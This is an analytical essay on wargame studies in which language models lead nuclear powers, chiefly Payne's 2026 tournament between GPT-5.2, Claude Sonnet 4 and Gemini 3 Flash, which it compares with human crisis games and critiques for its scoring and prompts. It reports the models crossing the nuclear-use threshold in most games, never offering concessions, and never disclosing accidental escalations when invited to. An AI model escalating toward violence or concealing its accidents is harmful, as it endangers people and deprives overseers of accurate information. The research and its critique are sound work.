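Language models can play a long crisis many times without human volunteers. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple conflict scenarios. That year Lamparth and colleagues gave national security experts and language models a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. They also reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded and didn't respond sensibly to differences between opponents. These models are now very old, and most such studies had the models make a single decision or used very simple payoffs.

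In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, one with 1,944 warheads and a smaller army, the other with 347 warheads and a larger army. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They picked from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of escalating further by accident, and only the side that made the move would know the escalation was accidental.

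At least one side crossed the threshold of nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. Payne counts any move at or above a single nuclear strike on the list as crossing it, including threats to destroy cities, so a few of these games may have had no actual strike. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents escalated two lesser moves by GPT-5.2 to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. At most, they returned their forces to their starting positions, which they did on about 7 percent of their moves.

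### Why the threats seemed to fail

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that starts with announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. After moves at or above nuclear use, they de-escalated 18 percent of the time according to the main text and 14 percent (four of 28) according to an appendix.

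These numbers don't measure deterrence very well. A deterrent threat succeeds if the opponent stays where it is, but Payne's test requires the opponent to de-escalate. That is closer to compellence, which is generally harder. In his separate count of conditional threats ("if you do X, I will do Y"), the opponent de-escalated after 77 of 285, and the 208 counted as failures include every case in which it held its position. To tell whether nuclear moves had any effect, one would also have to compare them with conventional moves in similar positions.

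The scoring is a larger problem. On each turn the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. So a side hit by a nuclear strike would usually lose territory if it backed down and gain it if it answered with a bigger strike. Nuclear moves also destroyed some of each side's forces, but the rules recognised mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A state that launched a nuclear attack and suffered retaliation a turn later could still win, so the rules mostly left out the way a second-strike threat is supposed to deter, which is by making victory impossible.

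The instructions pushed in the same direction. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, they said that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. In Ellsberg's terms, this set q close to 1 and s close to 0. Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting had primed the models, by pointing out that they behaved very differently under identical instructions. That is a good reply about the differences between models, but priming could still explain what they had in common, such as never conceding anything.

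Payne's finding that high mutual credibility sped up escalation rests on the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model playing itself | Credibility on both sides | First nuclear-level move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The pair with low credibility was the first to make a nuclear-level move. One of the two pairs with high credibility escalated quickly, and the other was the most peaceful in the tournament, with neither side going beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The Claude and GPT-5.2 games also used different scenarios. The games may show that it matters what a player is credible about. Opponents came to trust GPT-5.2 to show restraint and took advantage of it.

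Deadlines had the largest effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, then won six of eight games that had a fixed end. It crossed the threshold of nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This fits Ellsberg's model, because waiting is worth much less if the game will end in defeat on the next turn, as it is for a state about to lose a conventional war. However, the games with deadlines also had different and more frightening scenarios, such as the overthrow of the government, and Payne accepts that the two effects can't be fully separated.

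The accidents, which happened in 18 of the 21 games, are perhaps the most interesting part for the theory of brinkmanship. The instructions invited the models to tell the opponent when a move had been unintended, but no model ever did. Schelling's mountaineers both know that the ground is loose, whereas in these games each side knew only about its own accidents and took the other's for deliberate aggression. Accidents could therefore feed escalation without warning anyone that the situation was getting out of control.

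Payne lists other limits, including the small number of games and how quickly newer models would replace these three, which has since happened. A finding about GPT-5.2 may not hold for its successors, particularly if the restraint came from training, as Payne suspects but can't confirm from outside the company.

### Do people and models agree?

Nine percent of Schneider's teams used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, while at least one side used them in 95 percent of Payne's games. These rates are not directly comparable, because each team made one plan per crisis, while the two models in a game each made a choice on every turn. If each side had an independent 9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, at least one would do so within 11 turns, the average length of Payne's deadline games, about 87 percent of the time.

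Counting choices instead of games gives a similar result. The appendix lists 28 moves at or above nuclear use that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides had also made such a move on the last turn of all 21 games, the total would be 70 out of about 650 choices, or 11 percent. So at each choice, the models may have been no quicker to use nuclear weapons than the human teams were in their more serious crisis. But a team's plan covered a longer period than one of Payne's turns, which would make the models readier than the teams. Lamparth and colleagues still provide the most direct comparison. They gave people and models the same crisis and found the models more aggressive, but those models are several generations old.

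People and models differed more clearly in the reasons they gave. Many of the human players didn't want to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Payne found that Claude and Gemini mostly discussed nuclear strikes as one more option, while GPT-5.2 tried to limit them to military targets. All three treated all-out war as the threshold that mattered. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks because no leader has yet faced enough pressure to break it. The results from Schneider's human teams modestly support the first explanation, since most teams held back despite facing an invasion and a nuclear threat.

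Players in both studies also misjudged their opponents in ways that matter for a technological lead. Human teams trusted a cyberweapon that might stop working at any moment. Models identified warning signs in an opponent's behaviour but still predicted restraint. In one game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's threats as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack. Neither people nor models seem good at estimating s when they are winning.

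To compare people and models properly, researchers would need to have both play the same game under the same rules, with a heavy loss for any side whose cities are destroyed, even if it has gained territory. Some players would also need to face the situation most important to the theory, in which they have lost most of their forces, their cities are intact and the enemy still has missiles in reserve. The human players in these studies never had to decide whether to retaliate in that situation.
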